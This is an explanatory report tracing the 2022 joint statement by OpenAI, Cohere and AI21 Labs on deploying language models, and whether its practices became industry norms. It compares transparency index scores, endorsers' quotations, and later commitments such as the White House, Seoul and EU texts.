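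Still, the worker protection that the three companies gave as an example in June was the right to opt out, which OpenAI said it had believed Sama's workers already had. OpenAI's reply suggests it had relied on its contractor's assurances. A right to opt out does little for workers who don't know about it or are afraid to use it, so a provider that wants to follow this practice has to find out from the workers whether the standard is being met.

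### How much the three companies disclose

The best comparison of all three companies comes from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have published three times since October 2023. The researchers include Liang and Bommasani, who in 2022 had proposed the review board for access to models. They assess each developer's flagship model against 100 indicators and give one point for each indicator on which the developer discloses enough. The indicators cover what went into the model (data, labour and computing power), the model itself (including its risks and safeguards), and its use (including the usage policy and its enforcement). The index measures disclosure, so a company can score highly even if its model is unsafe or the workers are poorly paid.

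| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Cohere | 34 | declined | declined |
| Average of all companies rated | 37 | 58 | 41 |

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) is the only edition that scores all three companies. Its researchers searched for public information themselves, whereas Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) asked companies to submit reports for *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. This change in method helps explain why AI21's score rose by 50 points, but roughly half of its 2024 points came from information it had not previously made public.

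The new information included AI21's first model card for its flagship model, Jurassic-2. A model card is a short document that describes a model's properties and limits. Nearly two years earlier, AI21 had recommended that the whole industry document models' weaknesses. AI21 also gained four of the five points for usage policies in 2024, so it had at most one in October 2023. Unless the researchers overlooked something, AI21 was then disclosing very little about its usage rules and their enforcement, sixteen months after recommending that providers publish such rules.

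The 2025 scores are harder to compare with earlier ones. For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) introduced 55 new indicators, kept only nine unchanged, and deliberately made several indicators stricter. The average score fell by 17 points, so OpenAI's rank is more informative than its 14-point drop. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), OpenAI fell from second to fifth among the six companies that appear in every edition, while AI21 rose from fifth to first.

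OpenAI did better on the joint statement's practices than its total score suggests. It lost most of its points on the ingredients of its model, scoring zero on computing power and one of twelve on how it acquired its data. The three companies had never asked providers to disclose their computing power. On the subjects they did raise, OpenAI scored three of five on risks and four of five on safeguards, while AI21 scored three of five on each. Both were among the four companies, out of thirteen, that tested for risks before release and published the results with the model. OpenAI was also one of three that published evidence of how well their safeguards worked.

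Labour is an exception. Three of the twelve indicators on data acquisition concern the people who produce training data, including their pay and protections, so OpenAI can have met at most one of these. OpenAI wasn't unusual in disclosing so little. In 2024 Bommasani and colleagues found that, of the developers who acknowledged using outside data workers, only Stability AI disclosed their wages. Outsiders therefore still had little way to check whether OpenAI followed the last of the seven practices.

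AI21 disclosed more about its data in 2025, earning 11 of the 12 points. It also earned four of five points for its usage policy, compared with three for OpenAI, and all four points for describing how it wanted its model to behave. Some of its high score reflects its effort in dealing with the researchers, since it gained 19 points after they sent out their first assessment, more than any other company. It had also stopped disclosing some things, such as the energy it used for training. Its record as a provider may end there, because it has since stopped selling language models.

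Cohere is harder to judge. It scored 34 in 2023, slightly below average, and declined to participate in the next two editions. In 2025 Wan and colleagues rated six companies that hadn't submitted reports, but not Cohere. One company that declined that year said this kind of transparency wasn't appropriate for firms that serve businesses, and another said its team was too busy. Wan and colleagues didn't say which company gave which reason. Cohere sells mainly to businesses, but so do IBM, Writer and AI21, which had the three highest scores.

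## Who endorsed the practices, and did they become industry norms?

OpenAI, Cohere and AI21 Labs printed five supporting quotations beneath the joint statement. Three came from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, and the other two came from John Bansemer and Percy Liang. Bansemer led a project on AI and cybersecurity at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. Liang, of Stanford, was one of the academics who in May 2022 had proposed a review board for access to models.

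### What the endorsers promised

All five endorsers praised the effort, but none promised to adopt the practices. Anthropic called them "an important step in minimizing the harms of these models". Microsoft welcomed "this and other efforts", and Bansemer used almost the same words. Google affirmed that it is important to analyse models and their training data, but it called the statement a thoughtful step by "these AI providers", which suggests it saw the practices as other companies' policy. CSET posted a notice saying it "shows support" for the statement, but made no commitment of its own.

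Supporting the practices also required little of Google and Anthropic in June 2022. Google had published only papers about its largest models, and Anthropic didn't launch its chatbot, Claude, until March 2023, so neither was yet selling the public the kind of access that the practices govern. Microsoft had invested in OpenAI in 2019 and 2021, so it was not a neutral judge.

Liang's quotation is the most critical. Liang commended the three companies for a first step, but noted that the principles were high-level and came "from the perspective of model developers". Liang wanted more people from universities, industry and civil society to help write detailed ones, because the legitimacy of the process matters as well as the result. The joint statement was weak by that standard, because three companies that sold the same kind of service wrote it and described no consultation with anyone else,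 though they gave an email address for people who wanted to take part.

No developer of openly released models is listed as an author or endorser. EleutherAI, Meta and BigScience are missing, although OpenAI, Cohere and AI21 Labs hoped the practices would suit open release too. OpenAI didn't say whom it had asked, so these groups may have declined or may never have been invited.

BigScience and Meta each did part of what the joint statement recommended without having joined it. Solaiman recorded that BigScience released its BLOOM model in 2022 under a licence that forbids certain uses, but added that such licences are hard to enforce. Meta published a datasheet about the training data of its OPT-175B model.

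### Abstract advice and a missing update

The day after the statement came out, VentureBeat objected that the recommendations were "rather abstract" and that nobody could enforce them, even against companies that had signed up. It suggested that providers might be preparing for "soft compliance" with the European Union's AI Act, whose effects it expected to spread worldwide around 2025. It thought the advice on stakeholders might be the hardest to follow, citing Google, an endorser that had dismissed the heads of its own AI ethics team.

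The three companies had conceded some of this in advance. They called the practices preliminary and described publishing them as "a first step", which is a reasonable excuse for vagueness if further work follows. They also wrote that they would update the practices with the broader community over time.

That update seems never to have appeared. OpenAI's page still had the June 2022 text in August 2026, and AI21's copy still had the original wording in April 2025. By then OpenAI had long since dropped its requirement that applications be approved, one of the enforcement methods on the list.

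The suspicion that the companies were preparing for the EU's AI Act is harder to judge, because nobody has produced evidence of their motives. If they were, their joint statement covered little of it. For example, it doesn't address copyright or model security, which both became major subjects of the EU's later code of practice.

Some of the cooperation continued in a different group. In July 2023 OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the safety of the most advanced models, with Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, the three companies that had endorsed the practices. Cohere and AI21 Labs, which had written the practices with OpenAI, were not among the founders.

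### What became common practice

The practice that has spread most visibly is publishing rules on use. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, collected the policies of 30 developers, including OpenAI, Cohere and AI21. Twelve of the 30 released the parameters of their main models openly, so the practice had clearly crossed the divide over release. (Klyman went looking for developers that had such policies, so the number doesn't show how many others had none.)

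The policies varied a great deal in content. Klyman counted 127 different restrictions across the 30 policies. Anthropic's listed 69 of them, while Cohere's and OpenAI's listed 46 each. Twenty-six policies explicitly banned disinformation, and the same number banned harassment, but only seven mentioned weapons. Having a policy had become normal by 2024, but developers rarely disclosed how they enforced their rules, so outsiders had little way of knowing whether they did.

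Four later sets of guidelines and commitments cover much more of what the joint statement recommends. The closest to it is *PAI’s Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, which Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies, academics and civil society groups, released for public comment in 2023. It contains 22 guidelines, and how many apply depends on how capable a model is and how its developer releases it. A developer offering a frontier model (one at the leading edge of capability) through an API is supposed to follow all 22.

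In the expanded 2024 version, Partnership on AI asks providers to publish terms of use, limit and filter requests, test their models, and give customers safety documentation. This version is firmer on labour than the joint statement. Providers should make sure that data workers earn more than the local living wage, receive clear instructions, and can report problems and opt out of tasks. It also adds subjects the three companies left out, including testing by outsiders, protection against model leaks, and criteria for withdrawing a model.

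In July 2023, the White House obtained voluntary commitments from seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Cohere and others joined that September. The companies promised to have both their own staff and outsiders test models before release, to protect model parameters from theft, and to report what their models are and aren't suitable for.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored companies on public evidence that they had kept these promises. It gave Cohere credit for publishing bias and toxicity test results and for supporting safety research. It gave no credit for empowering a trust and safety team, because Cohere's documents mentioned a "Responsibility Council" but no such team. A score like this can miss work a company does privately, but it gives outsiders something to check, which the joint statement did not.

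Sixteen companies, including OpenAI and Cohere, made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each agreed to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below them. Under the joint statement, by contrast, a provider could document a weakness it had failed to remove and still release the model.

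The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI followed in July 2025. Signing it is voluntary, but companies that sign can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding. Its chapter on safety and security applies only to the most capable models. The table compares these four texts with the joint statement's seven practices, then covers three subjects the statement left out.

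| | Partnership guidelines (2023–24) | White House (2023) | Seoul (2024) | EU code (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules on use | yes | report suitable uses | report suitable uses | disclose any policy |
| Enforcement of those rules | yes | no | no | partly |
| Testing and reducing harm | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Documenting weaknesses | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Diverse teams, broad input | yes | no | partly | partly |
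| Publishing lessons | yes | partly | partly | partly |
| Labour standards | yes | no | no | no |
| *Danger thresholds* | partly | no | yes | yes |
| *Security of the model* | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| *Testing by outsiders* | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Signed by | not open for signature | OpenAI, Cohere | OpenAI, Cohere | OpenAI, Cohere |

Testing and documentation appear in all the later documents, but labour standards appear only in the Partnership's guidelines, probably because governments were mainly worried about what the models themselves might do. Governments had also shifted their attention from the spam, fraud and astroturfing of 2022 to weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control.

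Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, which made no commitments in 2022, later joined the White House and Seoul commitments and signed the EU code. AI21 joined neither set of commitments and was not among the code's first signatories.

Legislators introduced enforcement, which was VentureBeat's main concern. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026).

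Even so, the law doesn't require every practice. As Klyman pointed out, providers must disclose any acceptable use policy to the EU's AI Office and to firms that build on their models, but neither the AI Act nor the White House commitments oblige them to enforce it. Chinese rules come closer to the joint statement's practice of enforcing usage guidelines. Since 2023 they have required providers to warn, restrict or suspend users who break the law.

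### Following the citations

The later texts resemble the joint statement in several ways, but that alone doesn't show that anyone copied it. Citations are better evidence, and the clearest ones come from OpenAI.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, its March 2023 report on the risks and safeguards of GPT-4, cites the March 2022 post as its source for "OpenAI's deployment strategy" and again as background on harmful content. In line with the post's advice, OpenAI applied lessons from earlier deployments to GPT-4 and expected to learn more from this one, according to the system card.

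Altman (2023) cited both documents in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*. He cited the March post for a sentence about working hard to prevent risks before deployment, and the joint statement for a general one about fostering collaboration and open dialogue. He used the joint statement as evidence that OpenAI cooperates with others, but drew no specific practice from it. He went well beyond the statement in his own proposals, asking the government to consider licensing or registering models above a capability threshold, with outside testing and publication of the results.

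These citations show that OpenAI stood by its documents, but they are little evidence of what the rest of the industry thought or did. A few outside researchers also cited the documents. *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (2022), a paper led by Anthony Barrett, listed the joint statement among its references in the month the statement appeared. Klyman quoted the statement's advice on usage guidelines as a sign that norms had begun to emerge, but didn't argue that the statement had caused them.

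The March post was a source for a 2023 expert survey by Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*. The survey covered 50 safety practices that leading AI companies might adopt. Some were things companies already did, such as assessing risks before deployment, for which the March post was one of two sources. Of the 92 people invited from AI companies, universities and civil society, 51 replied. Ninety-eight percent agreed that companies should assess risks before deployment, and no item had a higher average score.

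OpenAI's idea can be traced from the March post into a discussion of standards, but the path is short. The experts agreed on average with all 50 items, so their approval wasn't specific to OpenAI's idea. Schuett and colleagues also chose the experts partly for their availability, and people from AI companies were more favourable than academics. The survey also contains some evidence against the joint statement's importance. Schuett and colleagues cited the statement as a case of AI companies proposing best practices, yet wrote in May 2023 that best practices "have not yet emerged".

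The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, cited neither OpenAI's lessons nor the joint statement among the 128 references in its 2023 policy paper *AI language models*. Its staff interviewed people from DeepMind, Meta and Hugging Face, but nobody from OpenAI, Cohere or AI21 Labs. Solaiman's survey of release methods covers attempts to agree on norms, including the Stanford proposal and an earlier project by Partnership on AI, but doesn't mention the joint statement.

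### Borrowed words or common habits?

The best evidence that the joint statement influenced anyone is the wording of Partnership on AI's guidelines. One guideline largely matches a sentence in the statement. Both recommend that providers "minimize potential sources of bias in training corpora" and then use techniques to minimise unsafe model behaviour. Another guideline groups approved applications, rate limits and content filtering, which are three of the four enforcement methods the companies had named.

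The Partnership doesn't cite the 2022 joint statement, but somebody in its working group probably drew on it or on company documents that share its language. The group included David Robinson of OpenAI and employees of Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. It also included Barrett and Markus Anderljung, a co-author of the expert survey, who had both worked on papers that cite the statement. Nobody from Cohere or AI21 took part.

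Borrowing a sentence is fairly modest influence, though, and it could have gone both ways. Partnership on AI had been publishing advice on the treatment of data workers since 2021, so the joint statement's line about labellers opting out may be based partly on that work.

Most of the other practices were also older than the statement. Klyman noted that websites, cloud services and public libraries had acceptable use policies long before AI developers did. Researchers had proposed model cards by 2019, and VentureBeat observed that Google had already used one for its PaLM model. The call for shared norms wasn't new either. Slator recalled that in 2021 Tamkin and Ganguli had urged the leading developers to set guidelines "that others may follow".

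Political commitments and legal codes seldom cite their sources, so citations can't show whether the joint statement influenced the White House, Seoul and EU texts. Their most distinctive provisions, such as danger thresholds and protection of model parameters, can't have come from the statement, which doesn't contain them. The texts overlap with it mostly on testing and documentation, which plenty of others also advocated. Common practice and a small circle of people who moved from one drafting group to the next explain this overlap at least as well as the statement's influence does.

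### Practice in late 2026

By the end of 2026 the leading companies had adopted practices that were not in the joint statement. In October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had given six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, much the same access as its own staff. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access. OpenAI's agreements with METR and three other outside assessors followed in November.

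In 2022 the three companies asked providers to evaluate their own models. The embedded evaluators are closer to what Liang wanted, since outsiders now examine the work and can publish what they find. But unlike banks, which can't choose their examiners, the companies chose the evaluators and set the terms.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. The joint statement had listed content filtering as one way to enforce usage rules but left each provider to decide how good a filter had to be. Anthropic still decides that for itself.
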